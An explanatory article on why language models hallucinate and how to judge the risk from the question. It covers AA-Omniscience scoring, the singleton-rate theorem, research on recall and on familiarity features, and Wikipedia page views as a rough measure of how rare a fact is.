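# Predicting from the question when a language model will hallucinate, and checking rare-fact answers

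## What hallucination is and how it is measured

A language model is a program that has learned to write from a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Much of what these programs write is true, but some is made up, and the made-up parts read just like the rest. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report asking three popular chatbots in May 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Kalai, who works at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is the paper's first author, so the team knew the right answer.

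ChatGPT replied that the dissertation was "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Llama, a model from Meta, gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. All three titles were wrong, as were the years, since the dissertation dates from 2001. None of the chatbots had searched the web. Each title is plausible for a computer science thesis, so the wording doesn't show that it is false. Someone who saw all three replies could work out that at least two were false because they disagree, but people normally see only one reply and would not have that clue.

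Each of these titles is a hallucination, a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. The definition excludes garbled text, which is not plausible, and a character's claims in a short story, which are not presented as fact. A response in which a model says it does not know or declines to answer is called an abstention. An abstention may be unhelpful, but it would not have given anyone a false belief about the dissertation.

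People also apply the word to other errors, some of which behave differently. One is contradicting a document the user has supplied, for instance by getting its figures wrong in a summary. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) quotes rates of 7% for GPT 5.4 and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash from a leaderboard that the company Vectara keeps for this error. These rates measure faithfulness to a supplied text, so they don't indicate how often a model is wrong when it answers without one.

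Misreading the question is another, separate failing. Kalai and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 every time, and other companies' models gave answers as high as 7. The correct answer, 1, can be found by counting letters in the question, so missing knowledge about the world hardly explains the error.

A model can also repeat a popular misconception it learned from errors and half-truths in its training text. The claim is false and sounds plausible, but the model did not make it up. The subject's obscurity does not help predict such errors, because popular misconceptions tend to concern popular subjects. A careless web search may even seem to confirm the claim.

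Developers build a language model in two stages, and Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to both. In the first stage, developers train the model on a huge collection of text until it can imitate that text closely. The resulting base model can continue a passage but does not yet behave like an assistant. The second stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant and also affects whether it guesses or abstains when it has no good answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage would produce some false statements even if the training text contained no errors, and that post-training does not remove them because most tests reward guessing. The finished model can answer from memory, using only what it took in during training, as the three chatbots did. It can also answer with retrieval, in which software fetches documents, for example by web search, and gives them to the model before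 it replies.

Two ideas matter most to someone who has to use the answers. The first is that a user can partly judge the risk from the question. The title of one researcher's thesis appears in few places in the training text, and models do badly on facts of that sort, so a user had reason to be cautious before seeing any of the three replies. A question about the capital of France would have carried very little risk. The second idea is that a risky answer is a hypothesis until evidence from outside the model supports it. ChatGPT's title was a usable hypothesis because the reader could have looked it up in a library catalogue and found that it was wrong.

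### How AA-Omniscience scores answers

To measure hallucination, a test has to treat a wrong answer differently from an abstention. Many tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank. AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, does distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, whose questions came from academic and industry sources.

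The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, among them law, health, business and software engineering. The models get no tools and so have to answer from memory. According to Artificial Analysis, another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then compares each response with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. From these grades the company works out three figures:

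- Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.
- The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Partial answers and abstentions count as zero. The score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right gets 0.
- The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by all the responses that were not correct, that is, incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

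On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum reasoning setting has both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (medium reasoning) and Gemini 4 Argon (high reasoning) have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%.

### Why the published rate is not the reader's risk

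The third formula leaves correct answers out of the denominator because it measures how often a model guesses rather than abstains when it fails to produce the right answer. A reader who has an answer and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong needs the wrong-answer share, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all answers the model gave. Artificial Analysis does not list this share among the test's main measures, but readers can calculate it from the measures it does list.

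Out of 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 would get 79 right. Its net score is 67, so 12 answers would be wrong (79 − 67), and the other 9 responses would be partial answers or abstentions. The hallucination rate is the 12 wrong answers out of the 21 responses that were not correct, or about 57%. The wrong-answer share is the same 12 out of the 91 answers that were either right or wrong, or about 13%. (Counting any partial answers among the 9 would lower this share slightly, but not below 12%.) A reader who mistook the hallucination rate for the wrong-answer share would think the model more than four times as unreliable as it was.

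If only the accuracy and the hallucination rate are available, the sum still works. Write a for the accuracy and h for the hallucination rate, both as fractions. The wrong answers then make up h × (1 − a) of all questions, and the wrong-answer share is

h(1 − a) / (a + h(1 − a)).

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Gemini 4 Carbon, at its high setting, an accuracy of 58%, a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54. Per 100 questions, 42 responses were not correct, and 11% of those is between 4 and 5 wrong answers, so about 7% of the answers it gave were wrong. The article's figures allow the same calculation for Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The table compares the four, using counts per 100 questions that are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

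| Model and setting | Correct | Wrong | Partial or abstaining | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 4 to 5 | 37 to 38 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |

The two Claude models rank in opposite orders on the last two columns. Fable 5.2 has the higher hallucination rate but the lower wrong-answer share. The hallucination rate is calculated only over questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Fable 5.2 has fewer of these, but it guesses at a somewhat larger part of them. For someone reading its answers, the extra correct ones more than make up for the higher rate of guessing.

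The Gemini models are safer by either measure, partly because they leave some questions unanswered. Out of 100 questions, Carbon leaves 37 or 38 without a full answer, and Argon leaves 50. Which model is preferable depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer, which these percentages don't measure.

Carbon's 4% on the leaderboard is for its medium setting and should not be combined with the 58% accuracy of its high setting. Voss puts the figure at 4.2% and describes it as the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. If Carbon's accuracy at the medium setting was at least 45%, then at most 55 responses in 100 were not correct, and at most 2 or 3 of those were wrong. This gives a rough upper limit of 5% for the wrong-answer share.

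Voss also writes that the model hallucinates "4.2% of the time", which is the usual misreading of the rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes the same mistake by defining the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. That definition cannot be right, because by the article's own figures a model would then get 54% of all questions right and 88% of them wrong. The 88% was the rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the original version of the test, where it was also the most accurate model, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By the formula above, about 43% of the answers it gave were wrong, which is still high but about half the headline figure.

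A low hallucination rate can also mislead, and that is more dangerous. A small model can get one by declining nearly every question. Suppose a model has the 8% rate of LFM3-1.7B and answers only 5 questions in 100 correctly (the 5 is made up for illustration). Of the other 95 responses, 7 or 8 would be wrong answers and the rest refusals. About 60% of the 12 or 13 answers it gave would therefore be false. The model would still look like one of the most trustworthy on the leaderboard, so a hallucination rate is nearly useless to a reader without the accuracy.

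### What version 1.1 changed

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It dropped the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy to tell models apart, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors. The company warns on its methodology page that the new scores are "not directly comparable with v1", the original version, whose scores appear in articles from late 2025 and much of 2026.

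The shift was small for most models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that net scores fell by an average of 2 points and a median of 0.6. The gap between the average and the median suggests that a few models lost much more than the rest, so no single correction would convert old scores into new ones.

Very large differences in score are still meaningful despite the change of question set. When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score just under 5. Changing the questions moved the typical model's score by less than a point, which cannot account for the gap between Claude 4.1 Opus's score and 67. Models have become much better at this kind of question within a year, although subtracting one score from the other doesn't show exactly how much.

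The 13% figure for Claude Fable 5.2 may not hold for a user's own questions. The test's questions are deliberately difficult, and version 1.1 removed the easiest, so the figure is probably too high for everyday questions, though it could be too low for very obscure ones. It is also an average over 42 topics, and models are not equally reliable on all of them. At the test's launch, Artificial Analysis found that no model led in all six subject areas. For example, Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law and xAI's Grok 4 did best in health. The most useful clue to which side of the average a single question falls on is how rare the fact is.

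## Why models get rare facts wrong

Kalai and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Because the answers differed, the model can't simply have been repeating one wrong date from its training text. It guessed each time despite the instruction.

A wrong birthday like this could have several causes. The training text may never have mentioned the date, which a model can't infer from other text. The model may have stored the date but be unable to recall it when asked a plain question. Or a more common association may have kept the model from giving the right answer or declining to answer. Researchers have evidence for all of these, though its kind and strength vary considerably.

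### Facts that follow no pattern

A model can get some facts right without having seen them. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that 2.345754 is less than 8.754, which follows from the rules for comparing decimals. The publication date of *The Shining*, 1977, can't be derived from a rule. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala (2024) called the first kind of fact systematic and the second arbitrary.

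Birthdays are arbitrary too, so knowing everyone else's would not help anyone work out Adam Kalai's. A model that has never seen his birthday cannot distinguish the true date from the 364 false ones (ignoring leap years).

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a statement about error rates using a simpler task they call Is-It-Valid, in which a program labels responses as valid or false. Half of the test cases are true statements of the kind found in the training text, and half are random but plausible falsehoods. Any language model can be used for this task by labeling a response valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible false responses.

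They then prove that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on this labelling task, minus two correction terms that are usually small. The program can only guess at random on birthdays it has never seen, so it mislabels about half of the cases. Doubling that error rate gives a lower bound close to 100% on the rate of false output. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model rarely mislabels a misspelt word, and the proof gives no reason to expect many spelling mistakes.

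### The Arbitrary Facts theorem

To get an overall error rate from this, we need to know how often a question will concern a fact that the training text never mentioned. We can estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing and that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds in a day, and 20 of them are of species she saw only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that her next bird will be of a species she hasn't recorded yet is about 20 in 100. If she has seen many species just once, there are probably many more she hasn't seen yet.

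The singleton rate applies the same idea to training text. It is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. Kalai and colleagues use it in their Arbitrary Facts theorem, which concerns an idealised setting. Each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers and independent of the answers to all other questions. The training examples contain no errors, only right answers and abstentions. In that setting, whatever method produced the base model, there is at least a 99% probability that

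err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ.

The symbols have these meanings:

- err is the share of the model's responses that are false, when questions come up as often as they do in the training data.
- sr is the singleton rate.
- |E| is the number of possible false answers to a question, and min|E| is the smallest such number for any question. For birthdays in a fixed format it is 364.
- N is the number of training examples, and ln N is its natural logarithm.
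- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the responses to which the model gives a probability above 1 / min|E|. They make up some share of the model's own output and some share of the training data, and δ is the difference between the two shares.

Suppose that the singleton rate is 20%, every question is about a birthday, and there are a billion training examples. Then 2/364 is about 0.0055. The next term is (35 + 6 × 20.7) / 31,623, or about 0.0050. The theorem gives

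err ≥ 0.200 − 0.0055 − 0.0050 − δ ≈ 0.19 − δ,

so at least about 19% of the responses will be false, minus the miscalibration term. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a perfectly calibrated model can get close to this limit. In the same example, a method exists that keeps the error just under 20%. For calibrated models, then, the singleton rate is very nearly the best error rate on offer.

The formula for the upper limit is what one would expect from a model that remembers every birthday it has seen, even once, and picks one of 365 dates for everyone else. Such a model errs on people whose birthdays it has never seen, and the singletons are used only to estimate how many of those people there are. The result therefore doesn't imply that a model will get the one-off facts wrong, and it doesn't explain why models also fail on facts they have seen once or a few times.

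The 20% is also an average, and the risk for a single question can be far from it. If 80 of 100 training examples give Albert Einstein's birthday and the other 20 each give the birthday of a different private individual, the singleton rate is 20%, although 20 of the 21 people appear only once. The model is very unlikely to get Einstein's birthday wrong, but it is nearly certain to give a wrong date for a private individual who is missing from the examples, if it answers at all.

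*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, appeared in *Nature* and applies the theorem to several kinds of fact. Country capitals appear many times in any large collection of text, so their singleton rate is zero and the theorem sets no lower limit on errors. This fits the fact that models rarely get capitals wrong. Most people's dates of birth and death, however, may appear only in an obituary, and details from the minutes of a town meeting are also likely to be singletons.

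Models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, and rarity in the training text does not fully explain this. Authors publicise their work, so a typical title appears on a personal page, in a CV and in other people's citations, and the singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

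### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem's setting is artificial, but experimental results are consistent with it. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, used simulations to study the link between one-off facts and hallucination. According to Uzunoglu and colleagues' summary, hallucination changed with the share of novel facts in the training data, as the 2024 version of the theory predicts. Miao and Kearns also deliberately miscalibrated a model by concentrating its probability on well-learned facts, and it hallucinated less. This is consistent with the −δ in the formula, because a larger δ lowers the floor.

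The assumption that unseen facts have equal expected probabilities is more doubtful. *Innovation* (2026) examines the 2024 version and separates two conclusions people draw from it: that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all, and that it does so at roughly the rate at which unseen facts come up. Both conclusions depend on conditions. Without the equal-probability assumption, the error term grows with the size of the training text until the bound guarantees nothing.

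Real subjects also have structure that helps a model guess. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and tested them on target formulas from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Training sets with more one-off facts led to more correct discoveries. Birthdays, case numbers and thesis titles have much less of this structure than chemistry does, and the theorem's assumptions seem reasonable for them.

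The most important restriction for users is that the theorem applies only to calibrated base models. A base model is close to calibrated because, if scaling some of its probabilities up or down would make it imitate the text better, training would already have made the change. Post-training has other aims, and a finished assistant need not stay calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues observe that a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. It would imitate human text badly, with a large δ. The *Nature* version goes further and states that assistants that have stopped hallucinating should be poorly calibrated.

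The theorem explains how models come to invent rare facts, but it doesn't set a minimum error rate for ChatGPT or Claude. Gemini 4 Argon's results on AA-Omniscience show that a model can largely escape the theorem's limit by leaving many questions unanswered. How far developers push a model to do this depends partly on whether the tests they care about reward guessing.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

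Many of the rare facts people ask about are somewhere in the training text. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that what used to be the usual explanation for errors on these facts is mostly wrong for the strongest models. That explanation was that the model had no room to store the facts or had seen them too seldom to learn them.

The WikiProfile test has ten questions on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It distinguishes encoding, meaning that the model has stored a fact, from recall, meaning that the model produces the stored fact when asked a plain question. One of the paper's examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

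To test encoding, the researchers gave a model the passage in which the fact appears, cut off just before the answer, and had it complete the sentence. The passages are about 100 words long and recreate the context in which the fact probably appeared during training. Because assistants don't always continue a text as expected, the researchers also used a version that replaced the last sentence with a question. They counted a fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to at least one of the two versions were correct.

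Calderon and colleagues tested recall by asking four questions about each fact without showing the model the source passage. Two questions followed the order of the source text ("Where did Oasis play its first gig?") and two reversed it ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"). A fact counted as recalled only if the model answered each of the four correctly more than half the time. They put every question eight times to 13 models from Google and OpenAI, both with and without "thinking", in which the model generates intermediate steps before it answers. This produced about 4.5 million responses.

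The strongest models, among them Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they still failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them, and they failed most often on rare facts. The researchers used page views as a rough sign of rarity and compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. The table gives the results for Gemini-3-Pro, and its last two columns count only facts that the model had encoded.

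| Facts from | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-viewed pages | 99.5% | 84.6% | about 96% |
| Least-viewed pages | 94.5% | 63.3% | about 83% |

Popular facts score 5 points higher than rare facts on encoding and more than 21 points higher on recall. Out of 100 rare facts, Gemini-3-Pro had failed to store 5 or 6, and had stored about 35 others that it could not produce when asked directly. Recall therefore accounted for about six in seven of its failures on rare facts.

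Part of the overall gap between encoding and recall comes from the scoring, which requires at least one success out of two for encoding but four out of four for recall. The comparison between popular and rare facts is more reliable because the same rules apply to both.

The older view, that models get facts wrong because they never stored them, still holds for small models. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3, with 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), failed to encode 85% of the facts, while the version with 27 billion failed to encode 23%. Larger models evidently store more, but in this family a growing share of the remaining errors came from failing to recall facts the model had stored. A small model that runs on a laptop may well lack a rare fact that a leading model from the same year has stored but can't recall.

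Almost all the models did worse on the reversed questions than on questions in the original order. GPT-5, for example, recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original order and 74% in reverse. When the researchers offered four possible answers, the disadvantage disappeared, and nine of the 13 models did slightly better on the reversed questions. A model that had never stored the link from the Boardwalk to Oasis should have struggled in both formats. The models seem to have stored such links but often fail to recall them when a question reverses the order of the source text.

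This matters to users because many natural questions are reversed. Encyclopedia articles usually start with a person or band and move on to details, but someone who has forgotten a name starts with a detail and asks whose it is. Rewording alone made no significant difference in 104 statistical tests by Calderon and colleagues, which compared wording close to the source text with more natural wording.

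Thinking before answering helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, shrinking the gap between them from 9 points to 2. In models built for thinking, it let them recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

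Thinking seems to help mainly when a model has already encoded the fact, since it recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded. Deducing the answer from other facts is unlikely to be the main reason it helps, because the questions need only a single step. When a model has not encoded the fact, thinking can still produce an educated guess, which Calderon and colleagues regard as less reliable and likely to encourage hallucination. They also note that other studies disagree on whether reasoning makes models more factual. In their own results, even the strongest models failed on 11% to 12% of facts after thinking. If a user has the option, thinking is worth switching on for a question about a rare fact, but the answer still needs to be checked.

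WikiProfile's main limit is that it draws on Wikipedia, which covers relatively prominent subjects and which developers probably weight heavily in training. Even facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia's pages are much less obscure than a birthday that appears in one local obituary. For facts as obscure as that birthday, the share that a model never stored is probably far higher than 5.5%, so missing facts are again a strong explanation for errors.

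WikiProfile also measures memory more than hallucination. The models were told to give only a short answer, and the scores exclude the few responses in which a model made no attempt. So when a model fails to recall a fact in this test, it usually gives a wrong answer, but in ordinary use it might have declined to answer.

### How common associations displace rare facts

When a model fails to produce a rare fact, it often gives a more common answer instead. In an example from *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025), the prompt describes Elon Ganor, a little-known technology entrepreneur and photo artist, and the model answers "Elon Musk". The training text repeatedly associates Musk with founding several technology companies, and that association outweighs the details that point to Ganor.

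One example can't show whether the model knew anything about Ganor. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, designed a test to separate ignorance from displacement. Each of its 2,925 questions names two similar scientists and gives a description that fits both, followed by one fact that rules out one of them. Their illustration describes a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity, and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the choices. The answer is Fermi, but special relativity is so closely tied to Einstein that a model may pick him anyway.

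The researchers also asked about the decisive fact separately for each of the two scientists, to see whether a model could supply it when the question contained no competing name. The table gives the results when the models were given only the names and the description.

| Model | Wrong, low thinking | Wrong, high thinking | Share of low-thinking errors where both separate answers were right |
|---|---|---|---|
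| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24% | 6% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 10% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3% | 78% |

At the low setting, each model had both facts available in more than half of the cases where it chose the wrong scientist. At most 5.5% of the errors at any setting were cases where the model got both separate questions wrong. When Hu and colleagues put the two scientists' profiles into the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors, and the worst was wrong 3.4% of the time.

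Gemini's low figures call for some caution because the researchers used a Gemini model to write the questions. The questions were also designed to mislead models, so the percentages don't indicate how often such errors happen in everyday use. The test does show that a model can answer a question correctly when it is asked alone, but get the same fact wrong when a strong association suggests a different answer.

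Hu and colleagues found that models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was more famous than the right one. With high thinking, GPT-5.2 was wrong on 8.2% of these questions and 13.5% of the others. All eight settings showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that models choose the wrong name because of particular links, such as between a scientist and a prize or a university, and that fame in general does not explain the errors.

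They could not see the training text of these commercial models, so they could not show directly that frequency was the cause. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *When the Wrong Key Wins* by controlling the text themselves. They invented 50 pairs of people who shared several facts and differed in one. Then they gave three small models further training in which one of the shared facts came up more often with one person than with the other. The more uneven the exposure, the more the models' answers leaned towards the person they had seen more often with that fact. On the researchers' scale, the lean rose from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral-3 and from 0.03 to 0.23 in Qwen2.5, but only from 0.002 to 0.06 in Llama-3.2.

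Only the exposure changed, so frequency must have caused the shift. The size of the effect evidently differs between models, and brief extra training on invented people is a limited substitute for the original training of a large model.

### How a familiar name can switch off the tendency to decline

Displacement explains why a wrong answer looks the way it does, but not why the model answers at all when post-training has taught it to decline if it has no reliable answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) investigates this by examining the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It identifies patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, which it calls features, and traces how some features strengthen or suppress others.

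Researchers first tested a model with an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. When they ran it without the conversation format, so that it behaved like a base model, it produced "Pickleball" as the next word in a sentence about which sport he plays. When they asked the same thing as a user would, its reply was an apology and a statement that it had no definite record of him. The difference came from a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question. For Michael Jordan, features that represent familiar people and known answers suppressed this default, and the model answered that he plays basketball.

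The researchers then altered these features to test whether they controlled the model's behaviour. When they switched on the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a sport, such as chess, instead of declining to answer. The model sometimes sounded uncertain when they weakened those features in the Jordan question.

The same thing can happen without any interference. In the full paper, on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the researchers asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined to answer. Some of the features for familiar people and known answers were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers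 suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy too. The familiarity of his name was apparently enough to make the model answer, even without knowledge of his papers.

Ferrando et al., in *Do I Know This Entity?*, independently found internal signals for known and unknown entities. Adjusting these signals could make a model refuse questions about well-known entities or invent details about unknown ones. The signals found in a base model also affected the assistant built from it, which suggests that post-training uses familiarity signals the base model already had.

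This is good evidence that such a mechanism exists, but not that it accounts for most hallucinations. Anthropic's team examined a handful of prompts in a model that is now several generations old. They had to raise the features far above their normal activity to get clear effects, and switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They also say that the features they found are only part of the mechanism.

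Still, the findings on recall, displacement and familiarity together support a practical rule that questions combining a well-known name with an obscure detail carry a high risk of hallucination. For example, the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation is an obscure detail about a much-published researcher. The model may not have learned such a detail, or may be unable to recall it, but it has many strong associations with the name from which to build a plausible substitute. A familiar name can also make the model less likely to decline. When the name is unknown, the detail is just as hard to produce, but a well-trained model is more likely to say that it doesn't know.

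The rule is an inference from these mechanisms, since none of the studies compared error rates for every combination of name and detail. It does not mean that questions about famous people are riskier overall. In Hu and colleagues' test, the models made fewer errors when one of the scientists was very famous, and in WikiProfile they recalled facts from popular pages better. Most of what people ask about Einstein has appeared in print thousands of times, but his fame does not make a model less likely to give a false answer about a detail that hasn't, such as the date he signed the lease for a particular flat.

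## Estimating how rare a fact is

The companies behind the leading models don't publish their training text, so a user can't count how often a particular fact appears in it. But a user can look up a popularity proxy, a public number that tends to rise and fall with that count, such as the page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. A proxy is useful only if models make more errors on rarer facts and the proxy tracks the count closely enough. Two papers from late 2022 gave the first good evidence for both.

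### Counting documents, then page views

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, mostly used models whose training text is public, so they could count documents directly. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. The count is a crude measure, because when the researchers read a sample of 300 matching documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

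Two checks count against the explanation that questions about rare facts are simply harder. People given the source text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on those that had few, because the first model had already got most of them wrong.

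The number of documents that mention Dante, with or without Florence, also predicts accuracy to some extent, because famous names appear alongside many other names. But among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the count for either name alone did not predict accuracy, so a famous subject doesn't make a correct answer more likely when the detail is this rare.

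Kandpal and colleagues also ranked the same trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five text collections. The Wikipedia ranking correlated with the rankings from the four larger collections at 0.87 to 0.91, where 1 means the same order. This agreement is the main reason to trust public proxies, but it may be weaker for very obscure facts, since most of the questions concerned facts found in at least a hundred documents.

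Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used only what a user can see in the question, not the training text. Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of fact, such as who directed a film or which country a place is in. They measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered about 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. For that model, the correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was roughly 0.4. Popularity therefore noticeably affects how likely the model is to be right, but leaves a lot of uncertainty about any single answer.

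How well page views predicted accuracy also depended on the kind of fact. Models often named a place's country correctly even when its page had very few views, apparently because the place's name gives a clue. Page views were a much better predictor for questions such as who directed a film, where the title gives no such clue.

Mallen and colleagues turned these results into a rule for when a model should search. For each kind of fact, they took questions with known answers and had the model answer each one twice, once from memory and once with a retrieved paragraph from Wikipedia. They then chose the popularity threshold that gave the most correct answers when the model used retrieval for subjects below it and memory for subjects above it. With its best setup, GPT-3 reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points better than the best method that treated all questions alike. Searching every time did worse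 partly because a bad paragraph could mislead the model. In one comparison, retrieval corrected 17% of the answers but made 10% wrong that had been right.

The thresholds are no use today because they depend on the model. Small models did best when they searched almost every time, while GPT-3, with one search method, needed to search for only about 40% of questions. Both papers also doubted that larger models would solve the problem at any practical size. That prediction has not held up well. The strongest models now store rare facts almost as often as popular ones, although, as Calderon and colleagues found, they recall the rare ones less reliably. The method still works on a small scale. Someone who regularly asks one model the same kind of question can test it on twenty or thirty subjects they know well, from famous to obscure, and see where the answers start to go wrong.

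### Two recent tests that seem to disagree

Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, had GPT-5 and two small open models write about 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. They ranked each class by Wikipedia page views in 2024 and split it into three tiers with equal total views. The top tiers are therefore very small. For rivers, the top tier contains only 81 of the roughly 41,000 that have an English Wikipedia page.

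Software split the responses into atomic claims, which are single statements that can be checked separately. A language model then labeled each claim as supported or not supported by Wikipedia. The table gives the share of GPT-5's claims labeled as supported.

| Popularity of the subject | Rivers | Natural disasters | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest third of views | 74% | 88% | 77% |
| Middle third | 63% | 85% | 72% |
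| Lowest third | 50% | 63% | 63% |

GPT-5 wrote about as much on obscure subjects as on famous ones, averaging 25 to 30 claims. About 8 of the claims about a popular river lacked support, compared with about 14 for a rare one.

The decline is real, but the table probably exaggerates it, because a claim without support is not necessarily false. Obscure subjects have short articles, which may leave out something true, and the gap between popular and rare subjects shrank by almost half when the checker received more Wikipedia pages. River lengths avoid part of this problem because the researchers could compare them with a recorded number. GPT-5's typical error was 51 km for the most popular rivers and 99 km for the least popular, even though popular rivers tend to be longer, which leaves more room for large errors.

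Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, got a result that looks quite different. They had models list all the facts they could about a subject as short statements, and compared the lists with reference text from the subject's Wikipedia article and a set of web pages. Precision is the share of the model's statements that the reference text supports. Coverage is the share of the facts in the reference text that the model listed. The paper calls this recall, but WikiProfile uses that term in a different sense. For the popularity test, they used 600 subjects in three equal groups, sorted by how many statements each has in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia.

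| Model and measure | Under 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, precision | 75.7% | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4, coverage | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, precision | 51.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, coverage | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout, precision | 51.1% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout, coverage | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |

GPT-5.4's precision barely changes with a subject's popularity. The 3.5-point difference between the least and most popular groups could be due to chance, since each figure comes from a sample of 1,000 statements. But its coverage is more than 50% higher for the most popular subjects than for the least popular.

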